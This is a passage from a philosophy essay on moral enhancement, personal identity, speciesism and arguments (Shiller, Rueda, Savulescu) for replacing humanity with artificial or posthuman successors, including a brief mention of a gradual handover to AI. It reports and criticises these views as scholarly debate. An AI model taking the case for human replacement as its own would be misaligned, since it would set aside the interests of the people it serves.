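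The man of forty might face a similar choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drastic treatment would bring a benefit of 100 to the person he would become, but his connection to that person would be only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A moderate treatment would bring a benefit of 40, with a connection of 0.9. If we multiply each benefit by the strength of the connection, the drastic treatment counts for 20 for him now and the moderate one for 36. The moderate treatment therefore serves his present interests better, even though it produces less good.

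This comparison is actually too kind to the drastic treatment, which would also weaken his connection to everything else in his future. Suppose that without any treatment his remaining life would contain 200 units of good, at a connection of 0.9. The totals would then be:

- With no treatment, 200 × 0.9 = 180.
- With the moderate treatment, 240 × 0.9 = 216.
- With the drastic treatment, 300 × 0.2 = 60.

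The moderate treatment is his best option, and refusing treatment is much better for him than accepting the drastic one. But the drastic treatment would be worth having if he were about to die without it, because 60 is better than nothing.

If McMahan is right, a moral enhancement serves a person's present interests only if it preserves enough psychological connection that the improved future, discounted for any weakening of that connection, is worth more than the future the person would otherwise have had. A gradual enhancement can fail this test even if each stage is closely connected to the next, because very little of the person's original psychology may remain at the end.

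The earlier example of a good vet suggested that an agent can serve a being's interests without sharing its values. But the vet leaves the dog much as it was. If a vet could turn a dog into a happier animal with entirely different tastes and attachments, it would be much less clear that the dog had benefited. To benefit a being while changing the being itself as well as its circumstances, an agent has to preserve some of what that being already cares about.

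The requirement may be fairly easy to meet. A man who became generous overnight could still love his daughter, remember his childhood and support the same football team, so his connection to his later self would probably be far above 0.2. The connection would be weaker if moral traits counted as heavily as they did for Strohminger and Nichols's participants. There is no agreed way to weigh a memory against a principle, so the numbers in these examples are only illustrative.

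*The Self and the Future* (1970), by the philosopher Bernard Williams, gives a well-known reason to doubt that connection matters so much. Williams imagines learning that someone will torture him tomorrow, but will first wipe out his memories and character. He thinks he would still be terrified. If that fear is reasonable, future pain matters to us in full however little else we share with the person who will feel it, and perhaps future happiness does too. The example is convincing for pain, which hurts whatever one's values are, but less so for the satisfaction of living generously, which the selfish man does not want and can hardly imagine enjoying. Many of the benefits of moral enhancement depend on the new values, so McMahan's discount is more plausible for those benefits than for pain.

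### Education, conversion and bad values

Education also changes people's values, and hardly anyone thinks that it harms children. The continuity requirement is compatible with this view. A girl of six shares few concerns with the woman she will be at thirty, but she would change almost as much without school. If her connection to her adult self is 0.2 whichever education she gets, a benefit of 100 from a good education counts for 20, and a benefit of 40 from a poor one counts for 8. The discount changes the ranking only when one option would preserve much more of her than the other. An adult offered an enhancement may face such a choice, because he can usually refuse it and stay roughly as he is.

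Religious conversion is a harder case, because it can be sudden and deep. Crutchfield mentions Saul of Tarsus, who persecuted early Christians and became Paul the Apostle within three days. He suggests that an event that breaks the continuity of a person's life story and changes many of their moral traits may result in a different person. But Paul kept his learning, his zeal and his belief in the God of the Hebrew scriptures, and in his letters he wrote with shame about having persecuted the church. People don't feel that sort of shame about what a stranger did.

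Paul's case suggests that people can survive a large moral change if they can make sense of it as part of their own lives. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* calls this the continuity of narrative identity, where narrative identity is the central motives, beliefs and values that make up someone's sense of self. It reports that several writers see drastic changes to identity as a reason to stop a treatment, but do not think mild or moderate ones are necessarily a problem. A person who takes a drug might also be able to fit the change into her life story, particularly if she had long wanted to be kinder.

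A person's approval of a treatment is poor evidence that it was good for them if the treatment itself produced that approval. The selfish man would probably be glad of even the drastic treatment afterwards, since he would then value generosity. But a treatment that made a generous man selfish might leave him just as pleased.

Some values are also hard to regret losing. If a committed racist took a drug that made him care about everyone equally, most people would think nothing worth keeping had been lost. Crutchfield says that a racist who reforms because he wants to may keep his identity, but many racists do not want to reform. Lee and Feldman's results should make us suspicious of the claim that racism was never part of such a man's true self, because people tend to see the values they approve of as part of other people's true selves.

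A better answer is that the continuity requirement concerns only what is good for the person who changes. It gives the racist a self-interested reason to refuse the drug, though this reason may be weak if he would keep his memories, friends and work. It doesn't give anyone else a reason to want racism to continue. Other people's interests could justify changing him even if the change were bad for him, just as they can justify imprisoning a violent man. Crutchfield allows that a utilitarian might accept killing a dangerous psychopath by moral enhancement to protect others, though he thinks traditional medical ethics would forbid it. Someone who already cares about other people may also have a good reason to accept a drastic enhancement. A woman who wants the hungry to be fed can want this even if the person who ends up feeding them is only faintly connected to her.

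### From one person to a lineage

The continuity requirement works because the man of forty has a stake in both halves of his life. He gives up part of what he is and hopes to enjoy the results. No one is in that position when the change takes many generations. If a species has no interests of its own, as Feinberg argues, no one's life gets worse just because distant descendants have different values. A woman born in three hundred years might share almost nothing with us and still be closely connected to the person she will be next week. Her happiness would count in full for her, so McMahan's discount gives us no reason to make her resemble us.

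A weaker requirement may still hold, because people have interests in what happens after they die. Someone who spends her life recording a dying language has an interest in other people being able to read it. To serve that interest for her sake, her descendants would have to value the language or care about what she had wanted. But such interests have limits. Many people have wanted their descendants to keep slaves or to marry within their faith, and few of us think we wrong them much by refusing.

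We may also be poor judges of whether a lineage is still the same. Tobia reports that people see improvement as preserving identity more than decline does, and that they judge countries and bands this way as well as Phineas Gage. A generation that approved of its successors would therefore tend to see them as a continuation of itself, even if the two had little in common.

The speed of change matters most to people who are still alive to see it. Suppose each generation lasts 25 years and keeps 95 per cent of the values of the one before, and the losses compound. People then share about 86 per cent of their values with their great-grandchildren, and the overlap falls below half only after 350 years, when nobody from the first generation is alive to suffer from it. If enhancement, or a gradual handover to AI, caused a similar loss every year, a woman who was thirty at the start would share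 less than half of her values with the people or machines in charge by the time she was forty-four. She might live among them for another forty years, and how well she lived would depend on whether they had kept their concern for people like her.

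## Benevolent superiors and the kind of being we are

Successors could be wise and kind without having any special concern for humans. In *The Human Prejudice* (2008), an essay on whether it is a prejudice to treat humans differently from other creatures, Bernard Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded and farsighted aliens who know a great deal about human history. They conclude that we will never get rid of our prejudices, so this part of the universe will not improve until they remove us. Williams claims only that good aliens might think this, and he asks what humans could say in reply.

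He starts with easier cases. If aliens came to eat us, we would defend ourselves, and he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights first. It is harder to know what to do about kind but disgusting aliens whose faces seem to seethe with worms and who want to live rather closely with us. Other aliens might be pleasant to look at and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that strong attachment to one's own species or culture causes conflict, so they would painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

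Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters. His collaborators appeal to moral principles that any rational being could share. If our peculiarities violate those principles, the collaborators have to let the aliens remove them. If the aliens then say that humanity itself must go, the collaborators may have no answer, because for all they know their reluctance is one more self-serving prejudice. The resisters can simply say that they are on the side of human beings.

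### Importance to whom?

Williams thinks that things are important only from some point of view, so he is not claiming that humans matter more than aliens in any absolute sense. He thinks people who feel that human life is trivial because the universe is so big are assuming that we have failed a test of cosmic importance, when there is no such test to pass or fail. When people hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they do all they can to get them out. They don't need to believe that humans have more cosmic importance than mice, because it is enough that humans are more important to us.

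Williams uses the same argument against Peter Singer, who thinks that killing a human is usually worse than killing an animal because most humans are self-aware and rational. He asks why these qualities should matter morally if being human does not. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters too, since we also value that. If they matter because a universe with rational beings is better, then the argument depends on the cosmic point of view again.

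But people who don't favour humans can also do without a cosmic point of view. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* point out that humans also make the judgement that humans are not more important. Someone can start from the idea that suffering is bad whoever suffers, just as Williams starts from loyalty to humans. His argument shows that the resisters need not rely on a superstition, but it doesn't show that the collaborators do. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and claims little more than this. He says that someone who values rationality and the capacity to feel, but not humanity, has values with no firmer foundation than Williams's.

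Williams also argues that completely impartial concern would be unbearable. Many utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who is aware of all suffering and cares about it equally. Williams thinks that if we took in what this observer does, we would want to annihilate the planet. Singer replies, in a passage that Grau quotes, that he has always counted happiness as well as suffering, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect the balance to favour annihilation. Grau answers that anyone who felt so much pain would be too tormented for the world's pleasures to offer much consolation. That is plausible as psychology, but such torment is a poor test of whether the world is worth having. A surgeon who felt all her patients' pain would stop operating, even though her patients would be worse off.

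### Loyalty to humans and racism

Singer charges that giving a being's interests less weight because it isn't human is speciesism, a prejudice like racism. Racists also favour those who are "one of us", but they mean a smaller group. As McMahan describes, the philosopher James Rachels drew the uncomfortable conclusion that if we may treat an animal in a certain way because it lacks certain abilities, then, other things being equal, we may treat a human who lacks them in the same way.

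Williams thinks that one of two differences between favouring humans and racism is how people justify them. Racists who have to defend themselves usually claim that the people they despise are less intelligent or less moral, a false claim they believe because it suits them, whereas people who favour humans treat "it's a human being" as a sufficient reason. Williams admits that this doesn't prove they aren't prejudiced. Savulescu replies that racists could give up their rationalisations and appeal to race alone. They would be just as racist, so the absence of rationalisations can't be what makes loyalty to humans acceptable.

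The other, more important difference is that animals can't ask for a justification or argue with the one they get, so the only question there could be about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about black people is already prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves. But this difference doesn't help the resisters, since the aliens may argue better than we do. Williams recognises that the aliens raise a new kind of question. The resisters have to rely on loyalty itself, which he compares to the loyalty of Basques defending their culture against assimilation.

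Whether a loyalty is acceptable usually depends on what people do because of it. Parents may spend their savings on their own children, but they may not rob the neighbours to do it. Racists have often used loyalty to their race as an excuse for taking other people's land, votes and freedom. Humans who refuse to let aliens remove them are not taking anything from the aliens. Their loyalty is therefore much easier to defend than racism, though it would be harder to defend if our survival condemned others to misery. It is also easier to defend than factory farming, in which humans do the harm. Williams himself says that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies towards animals.

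The collaborators may also have a better answer than Williams suggests. Many people believe it is wrong to kill innocent people without their consent, even for the sake of a better world. This principle would protect innocent aliens from us too, so someone who accepts it can resist the aliens without any loyalty to a species. Williams's challenge is hardest for people who judge actions only by how much good they do overall. But a right not to be killed wouldn't rule out ending humanity by persuading everyone to stop having children. Anyone who still objected would probably have to care whether there are humans.

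Shelly Kagan has a different reply to Singer. In *What's wrong with speciesism?* (Kagan 2016), he says that Singer's charge convinced him for a long time, but he now argues that Singer has not shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. According to DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, part of Kagan's argument is that plants also have interests, such as an interest in getting water. If so, Singer also ignores some interests when he counts only those of beings that can feel, and Kagan thinks Singer has only intuition to justify this. DeGrazia answers that drought may damage a plant, as lack of oil damages a car, without harming it. That seems right if interests require desires, as Feinberg argued.

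Kagan also doubts that most people are speciesists. In a lecture summarised in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he pointed out that nobody thinks Superman matters less for belonging to another species. Kagan thinks people care whether someone is a person. According to Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, animal ethicists commonly hold the opposite view, because people do dreadful things to animals that they would never dare do to humans. But the animals that people treat worst are usually not persons either, so their treatment can't show whether people care about species or personhood. Humans who are not persons are a better test, and most people think it would be terrible to do those things to them.

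### Savulescu's answer

Savulescu replied to Williams in *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings* (2009). Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, calls this the most thorough attack on Williams's argument. Savulescu holds that being human only means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with other humans, and that neither matters morally in itself. He thinks people really value the characteristics that make someone a person. As evidence, he notes that doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of some patients with severe brain damage, though these patients are still human. Grau denies that disconnecting a tube shows that we don't value the patient's life. He also borrows the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead, although a corpse can't think or feel.

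Part of the dispute is about what reasons are. Williams thinks that someone has a reason to do something only if she could arrive at it by deliberating soundly from what already motivates her. Savulescu objects that, on this view, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. He thinks that we have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whatever we happen to want. Grau answers that such parents might come to care after deliberating. He adds that even if some reasons don't depend on anyone's motives, a reason to care about humanity could be one of them. That seems correct, so Savulescu could be right about reasons in general and still be wrong about whether we have a reason to care about humanity.

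Savulescu says we may resist aliens who want to kill us for the sake of a better world, on grounds of self-interest and autonomy. Morality can require people to die for their country, but they might still have most reason to desert. Grau fairly objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether the collaborators could justify resistance morally. Self-interest also protects little beyond the lives of the people resisting, and Savulescu's conclusion about who should come after them is much less reassuring. He writes that, instead of continuing the human line, we "might have reason to save or create such vastly superior lives".

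"Might have reason" is a cautious phrase, since stronger reasons could exist on the other side, and the sentence does not imply that anyone may kill existing people. But "save" covers rescues, and Savulescu accepts that on his view smarter people have more of a right to live. He thinks moral status rises gradually with a being's capacities, without the thresholds that Buchanan and Agar argued about.

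Singer replies to Williams that it is wildly implausible that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing our species. But if there really were no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, Singer would say, "I'm on the side that does what is right," and would reject the instinct to side with his own species, just as he would reject siding with his own tribe.

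Singer is probably right that wise aliens would find an alternative, such as leaving us alone on our own planet. But they would look for one only because they considered our deaths bad. If they cared about everyone equally, they would protect us whenever that was best overall, and only then. A successor that was completely good by Singer's standard could therefore sacrifice human interests without making any moral mistake. It would treat them as special only if it shared some of the loyalty that Williams defends.

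### Who "we" are

Someone who sides with "us" has to say who is included. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we wouldn't be very bothered, and concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau agrees about the reaction but thinks it shows only that people don't use "human" to mean a biological species. We would still think of our silicon neighbours as human in the ordinary sense.

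Four other beings are harder to classify. One is a woman with a cognitive disability so profound that she will never speak or make plans, though she feels pleasure and pain and enjoys her mother's voice. Another is a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have raised to the ordinary human level. The third is a computer emulation of a man's brain, which talks as he did and has his memories. The last is a descendant of ours after thousands of generations of enhancement. The table shows which beings count as one of us under each of five definitions of "we".

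| Who "we" are | Disabled woman | Enhanced chimpanzee | Emulation | Remote descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the human species | Yes | No | No | Yes by descent, perhaps not by genome or interbreeding |
| Persons | No | Yes | Yes, if it is conscious | Yes, if it is still self-aware and rational |
| Beings that can feel | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can feel | Yes, if it can still feel |
| Persons and beings who could have been persons (Kagan) | Yes, unless her genes ruled it out | Yes | Yes, if it is conscious | Yes, if it is still self-aware and rational |
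| Participants in a shared form of life | Yes | Yes, if it lives among people | Probably, if it lives much as people do | Depends on how it lives |

Biologists and philosophers disagree about what a species is. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, lists three things that accounts of species generally include: common descent, similar genomes and the potential to interbreed. Humans now alive share all three, at least across whole populations. Our remote descendants would share our ancestry, but genetic enhancement might change their genomes so much that they could not have children with people like us.

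This need not have happened at any particular moment. Suppose people could have children with anyone born within a thousand generations of them, but with nobody further away. Every child would belong to the same species as its parents, yet people two thousand generations apart could not interbreed. Relying on descent alone would avoid this problem, but it would include far too much. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor, but few people would say that chimpanzees preserve that ancestor's kind in the way we hope our descendants will preserve ours.

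Singer favours the philosopher Michael Tooley's definition of persons as beings who are aware of themselves as existing over time. This includes the enhanced chimpanzee, which seems right. According to the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011), chimpanzees with the autonomy and practical rationality of adult humans would have "human" rights if those capacities are the basis of such rights. But the definition excludes the disabled woman and newborn babies, and it includes Williams's aliens. If "we" are persons, some of us would survive even if the aliens wiped out humanity, because the aliens are persons too.

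We could define ourselves as beings that can feel. This definition includes the disabled woman, and it would include the other three if they can feel. But it also includes mice, so by that standard we would still exist if mice were the only animals left on Earth.

**Beings who could have been persons.** Kagan's proposal, modal personism, is meant to include the disabled woman without relying on her species alone. McMahan explains the reasoning in *On 'Modal Personism'*. Humans belong to a kind whose typical members are persons, meaning self-conscious and at least minimally rational beings. So a human who is not a person and can't become one could still have been one if her early development had gone differently. Kagan thinks this gives her a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, which could never have become a person.

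DeGrazia doubts that what might have been can matter in this way. If a kicker in American football narrowly misses a field goal, his team's supporters may regret it more than a wild miss, but the team gets no points for nearly scoring. He also compares two babies born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness, one because something went wrong in the womb and the other because of its genes. If a being could not have existed with different genes, only the first baby could have been a person. Kagan's view therefore gives the first baby a higher status, though neither will ever be aware of anything. McMahan goes further, arguing that only a conscious being could have been a person, which would exclude most people who were severely impaired from the start.

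Technology would make the view even stranger. McMahan imagines inserting genes into a dog that slowly improve its brain until, after several years, it is a person. DeGrazia argues that once anyone could do this, every normal dog would be a being that might have been a person. On this view, ordinary dogs would then rise in status because of a laboratory discovery, and would outrank some disabled humans whom nobody could turn into persons.

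One could say instead that it is enough to belong to a species whose typical adults are persons, whether or not the individual could have been one. This would include the disabled woman whatever the cause of her disability. Singer notes in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), his reply to Kagan, that defenders of natural law ethics commonly hold this view and that it already has many critics. An obvious difficulty is that it bases her status on what other people can do. Kagan himself is not confident that anyone can adequately defend modal personism.

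**A shared form of life.** Grau thinks the ordinary idea of a human being, which people had long before they knew about genes, is what matters. He quotes the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that our responses to one another help to form this idea. The disabled woman clearly belongs to this shared life, because she is somebody's daughter, she has a name and birthdays, and her family will mourn her when she dies. An enhanced chimpanzee who went to school and had human friends might come to belong too, and so might an emulation who kept phoning his sister every Sunday. But if the emulation ran a thousand times faster than his sister and split into hundreds of copies, he and his sister might soon share little of their lives.

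But people's responses are unreliable. Slave owners knew that enslaved people had names and families, and still refused to treat them as fully human. A defender can say that the slave owners failed to respond to a life they did share. That answer works well for other humans but gives less guidance about remote descendants. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* argues for keeping humanity human, and finds in the ruins of Pompeii a connection between the people who lived there and us. It also admits that what counts as human is "awfully subjective", and turns to Shakespeare for help.

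### Protecting someone and surviving as them

Most people would probably want the disabled woman to count as one of us, whatever caused her disability. They would want the chimpanzee to have the protection that people have, and the emulation too if it really thinks and feels. They would not want mice to count as one of us, and would hope that our remote descendants had more in common with us than ancestry. None of the five definitions fits all these judgments. The definition based on a shared form of life comes closest, but it would exclude an enhanced chimpanzee that had spent its life alone in a laboratory and would need protection more than most.

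An obvious repair is to count anyone who is human or a person as one of us. This protects the woman, the chimpanzee and the emulation, and leaves out the mice. But it also includes Williams's aliens and any descendant who can reason, even one who cares about nothing we care about.

The repair fails because people want one definition to settle both who deserves protection and whose survival would count as ours. An enhanced chimpanzee may deserve every right we have, but if such chimpanzees were the only persons left, few people would say humanity had survived. Conversely, the disabled woman is unconditionally one of us, but if everyone in the next generation were as disabled as she is, most people would think something terrible had happened to humanity.

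Whether a given successor preserves us depends on which definition we choose for the second job. If conscious emulations replaced the last biological humans, our species would be extinct, but persons would still exist. If Williams's peaceful aliens removed everything that makes our cultures distinctive, our species would survive with its genome intact, but much of our form of life would disappear. Remote descendants who could not have children with us might no longer belong to our species but still share parts of our form of life, such as singing to their babies and burying their dead.

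How we define "we" also affects whether successors would have to keep human values. If "we" are a biological species, our successors could preserve us without keeping any of our values. If "we" are persons, they would only need to be self-aware and rational. But if "we" are those who share a human form of life, successors who cared about nothing that humans care about could not preserve us, because caring about those things is a large part of that life.

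Even successors who preserved the kind of being we are might treat biological humans badly. Emulations could keep up our friendships, jokes and funerals among themselves while letting the last biological humans starve.

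## Replacing humanity with beings whose lives go better

Savulescu remarks that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line, without saying what the reason would be. The simplest answer is that the new lives would be better for whoever lived them. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) accepts this answer and concludes that our species should die out to make room for artificial creatures. Rueda builds a similar case for a posthuman species, one with far better health, intelligence and happiness than ours, but then rejects that case. Both arguments require only that the successors' own lives would go well, not that they have a higher moral status than humans or do anything for us.

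### Choosing who will exist

It is hard to say who benefits when a better-off group exists instead of a worse-off one. Suppose a woman has a temporary illness. If she conceives now, her child will have a painful condition but a life worth living. If she waits until she recovers, her child will be healthy. Most people think she should wait. But a child conceived later would be a different child, because it would come from a different egg and sperm. If she doesn't wait, she hasn't made the child she has worse off, because that child would otherwise never have existed. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons*. It also arises for large policies, because they change who has children together and when. If such policies ruin the climate, most of the people who suffer from it in two hundred years may be people who would never have existed under different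 policies.

Under Savulescu's Principle of Procreative Beneficence (2001), parents in such cases should select, from all their possible children, one whose life will probably go at least as well as any of the others' would. The woman then has a reason to wait, even though waiting benefits no particular child. Rueda points out that the principle is conditional. It applies only to people who are going to have a child and doesn't require anyone to have children.

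Savulescu had medical choices in human reproduction in mind, but Shiller and Rueda both apply the idea to humanity as a whole. Most people want humanity to have descendants of some kind, so the condition is met. If we could have happier descendants who were not human, the same reasoning seems to favour them. Shiller thinks it is morally irrelevant that such descendants might be made of silicon and that nobody would have given birth to them.

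Procreative Beneficence is harder to extend to humanity than it looks. A couple choosing between two embryos will have one child either way, but humanity would also be choosing how many beings to create, and the principle gives no way to decide whether six billion excellent lives are better than ten billion decent ones.

### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish. They could fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics, and they would be conscious, which is the most disputed part of the assumption. Shiller also assumes that we could fairly easily leave out our own faults. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So we age and fall ill, want things we can't have, give in to temptations that harm us, and are cruel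 to one another. Shiller sees no reason why every intelligent being must have these problems.

Shiller's moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle, which requires us to make future generations much better off whenever we can do so with relatively little sacrifice. He supports it by comparing it with the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which forbids us to improve our own well-being when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Both principles apply even if our choice changes who will exist. Few people would excuse wrecking the climate for economic gain on the grounds that the victims will owe us their existence. Most people therefore already accept the principle about harm, and Shiller argues that they should accept the one about benefits too.

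A natural objection is that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. But this distinction normally applies to a particular person whose life gets worse or fails to get better. When our choice determines who will exist, there may be no such person, and we may simply be choosing between a group with lower well-being and a different group with higher well-being. A rule against lowering well-being could then only require us to choose the better-off group. Shiller adds that almost every policy with large effects on the far future will have some bad ones, so we could hardly ever justify such a policy if benefits to future people counted for little.

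Someone could still separate the principles by saying that we must not create people who will have a serious complaint about the conditions they live in. People born into a ruined climate might have one. Humans who aged normally and had decent lives would not, and artificial creatures who never existed could not complain about anything. But a defender of this view must explain how people can have a complaint about a policy without which they would never have been born, which is the non-identity problem again. Shiller considers another suggestion, that we must not make the future worse than it is already on course to be but need not make it better. He doubts that the future is on any such course when so much depends on what we choose.

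With these materials, his argument is fairly short:

1. Human lives are much worse than lives could be.
2. Well-designed artificial creatures would have lives much closer to the best possible.
3. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and would produce more well-being if we used them for artificial creatures.
4. We could replace ourselves without much cost to people now alive.
5. So once we can make such creatures, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

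He calls this conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, and he leaves open whether it would be wrong to carry on as we are. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. The thesis does not justify forcing replacement on people who object. He doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide, and he doesn't want to stop anyone from having human children.

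Gradual decline could take centuries. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half as large as the last. Starting from eight billion people, the tenth generation would still number about eight million, some 250 years later, and the last person would be born after about 800 years. For most of that time, humans would be a shrinking minority among more capable beings and would need those beings to treat them well. Shiller expects that we could make our creations deeply caring and respectful, but their designers would have to choose those traits.

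The claim in step 4 that the sacrifice would be small is also open to doubt. Shiller says the last humans need not feel despair or loneliness, because they would have the company of one another and of their artificial progeny. But Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that people who knew extinction was imminent would often become despondent and lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value. Artificial heirs might prevent some of this. A scientist could bear to leave her work unfinished if her heirs were going to finish it, but they would have to care about the science. Even then, many people very much want human grandchildren and would not see giving them up as a small sacrifice. Since Shiller would let these people have children, humanity would die out only if couples averaged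 fewer than about two children for many generations.

### Imperfection, improvement and diversity

Shiller answers three objections. One is that our limitations make our lives better, because difficult achievements are worth more and a person who always got what she wanted might be happy but have a meaningless life. He agrees that some limitations are good for us, but argues that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans had just the right amount of misery. Nobody teaches children to manage money badly so that they will appreciate being solvent later. Designers could also give artificial creatures any imperfections that turned out to be good for them, including death, gambling problems and a neurotic inability to find love.

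Shiller seems to answer the objection that a limitation is less worth overcoming if somebody put it there on purpose. He allows that self-imposed limits may add less to a life than external ones, but a creature would not have imposed its designers' limits on itself, any more than we chose to be mortal.

A second objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to start from scratch, because our bodies were not made to be easy to fix and our traits depend on complicated interactions between genes and environment. Even perfect humans would need food and a lot of space, while artificial creatures that did not live on organic material could get much more out of the same resources. This may all be true, but improving humans can help people who already exist, an advantage he does not discuss. A woman who is afraid of dementia has reason to want a cure,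 and it would be little comfort to her that her successors could not get the disease.

The third objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and giant pandas do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. He also notes how much natural diversity humans have destroyed, and suggests that an artificial population could use part of the Earth and return the rest to nature. But in a footnote he says it is about as plausible that we should also replace all animal life on Earth, to end wild animals' suffering. These two proposals conflict, and his argument from well-being seems to favour replacing the animals.

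He adds that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities if their existence was valuable. This would weaken the call for extinction but leave most of his proposal intact, since nearly all the resources would still go to artificial creatures.

### Rueda's route to self-extinction

Under Rueda's Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, we have a moral duty to direct human enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than ours. The duty would fall on humanity collectively, like the duty to deal with climate change. Many supporters of enhancement would not accept this principle, because they want people to be healthier or cleverer and regard a new species as at most a side effect. Rueda answers that if we take the far future seriously, we can't ignore a side effect as large as the end of our species.

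The case for extinction comes from adding strict impartiality to the principle. If well-being counts equally whoever enjoys it, we should produce as much of it as we can, even if another species enjoys it instead of ours. Rueda supposes that posthuman lives contain, on average, twice as much welfare as human lives. A posthuman future could then be better than a human one even with a smaller population, and a strict utilitarian would have to prefer it. Self-extinction would be a duty, though most people would consider it a heroic sacrifice at best.

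Suppose the choice is between ten billion humans with a welfare of 50 each and six billion posthumans with a welfare of 100 each. The human total is 500 billion and the posthuman total is 600 billion, so someone who wants the largest total should choose the posthumans. If there could be only four billion posthumans, their total would be 400 billion, and the same person should choose the humans. Someone who cared only about average welfare would choose the posthumans in both cases, even if there were only a thousand of them.

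One objection is that posthumans do not exist yet, so they have no preferences for us to satisfy. Rueda agrees that this would persuade some utilitarians who care about satisfying preferences. But he cites the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, should count possible happy people's interest in existing. Classical utilitarians don't need the odd claim that people who may never exist have interests, because they can say that a world with more happiness is better.

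Impartiality also supports human extinction only if the survival of humans would limit their successors. If both populations could exist without taking anything from each other, the total would be 1,100 billion, and a utilitarian should want both. Rueda's argument therefore depends on something like Shiller's claim that the two populations would compete for limited resources.

Rueda ultimately rejects the principle for three reasons. The first is that the transition would be dangerous. Much of the population would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably coexist, and one group might dominate or attack the other. A supporter could reply that a mixed world might still be better than one without posthumans. Rueda answers that the principle requires complete replacement, so a mixed world would not satisfy it. This is a problem for the principle as he words it, but a utilitarian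 who wanted more happiness could accept a mixed world.

His next objection is about justice between generations. The generations before posthumanity would pay for the research, live through any social upheaval and have less to spend on problems such as poverty. Laboratory animals would suffer too. Those earlier generations would get some benefit from enhancement, and a utilitarian could say that the happiness of posthumans would make up for the remaining burdens. Rueda replies that posthumans may never exist, since an asteroid or a nuclear war could come first.

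That uncertainty alone would not stop a patient utilitarian. Suppose the transition reduced welfare by 300 billion units, and each posthuman generation then had 100 billion more than a human one would have had. If success were certain, the gains would make up for the loss in three generations. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected gains would take thirty generations to do so, which is not long for someone who thinks in millions of years. The objection is much stronger for people who think it matters who is harmed and who benefits.

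### If posthumans do not value what we value

Rueda's remaining objection, which he calls the alignment problem, is the most serious. It is that we may not know what would make a posthuman life good. People's values change over time, and those of a new species could differ from ours far more than our grandchildren's will. Rueda cites the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who argued that we should not plan utopias for future generations because they are unlikely to share our values.

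According to Agar's species-relativism about valuable experiences, members of one species can be right to value experiences that have no value for members of another. A dog is right to enjoy sniffing lamp posts, but we miss nothing by not doing so. Agar opposes radical enhancement partly because it could cut us off from experiences that give our lives meaning. For instance, someone who could run a marathon in ten minutes might get little satisfaction from finishing one. Rueda takes the same idea to imply that the improvements we choose for posthumans may not serve their real interests.

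Replacing humanity with posthumans could go wrong in two ways. Posthumans might get everything we wanted for them, find it worthless and have bad lives, like a child whose parents spend years preparing her for a musical career she hates. Or they might flourish by their own standards while caring about nothing that we recognise as good. If anyone had made a mistake in this second case, it would be the humans, who gave up their own future for goods they saw no point in.

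A supporter of replacement can point out that we already improve animals' lives without sharing their values. Rueda answers that posthumans might have more moral autonomy than we do and hold many different views about well-being. He also notes that scientists can study animals to find out what they prefer, while posthumans do not exist. People would therefore have to decide whether to make way for posthumans before they could study any, and if replacement went badly, there might be no humans left to correct it.

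Shiller could reply that designers would not have to guess, because they could make their creatures want the lives they were going to have. But they could then also produce creatures that used almost no energy and were ecstatic about sorting gravel. If well-being is only pleasure, or getting what one wants, these might be the best successors available, and his argument would imply that we should cover the planet with them. He would probably object, since he admits that a happy life can be meaningless and that a world of identical creatures would lack something of value. But then human designers would have to judge that love and novels make a life better than gravel does, and they would have to start from human values to do so.

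It might be safer to let posthumans decide for themselves. Rueda suggests they may have an interest in being able to develop the kind of well-being that fits their own values. This is a good approach to raising children, whose needs we know fairly well. But he concedes we can't tell which capabilities posthumans would need without knowing what they would be like.

According to Rueda, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading defender of enhancement, argues that our present values are enough to give us some reason to want radically more intelligence, more emotional control and longer, healthier lives, because we already value these things. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, a posthuman tells a human reader that the best moment of the reader's life does not come close to what posthumans have now.

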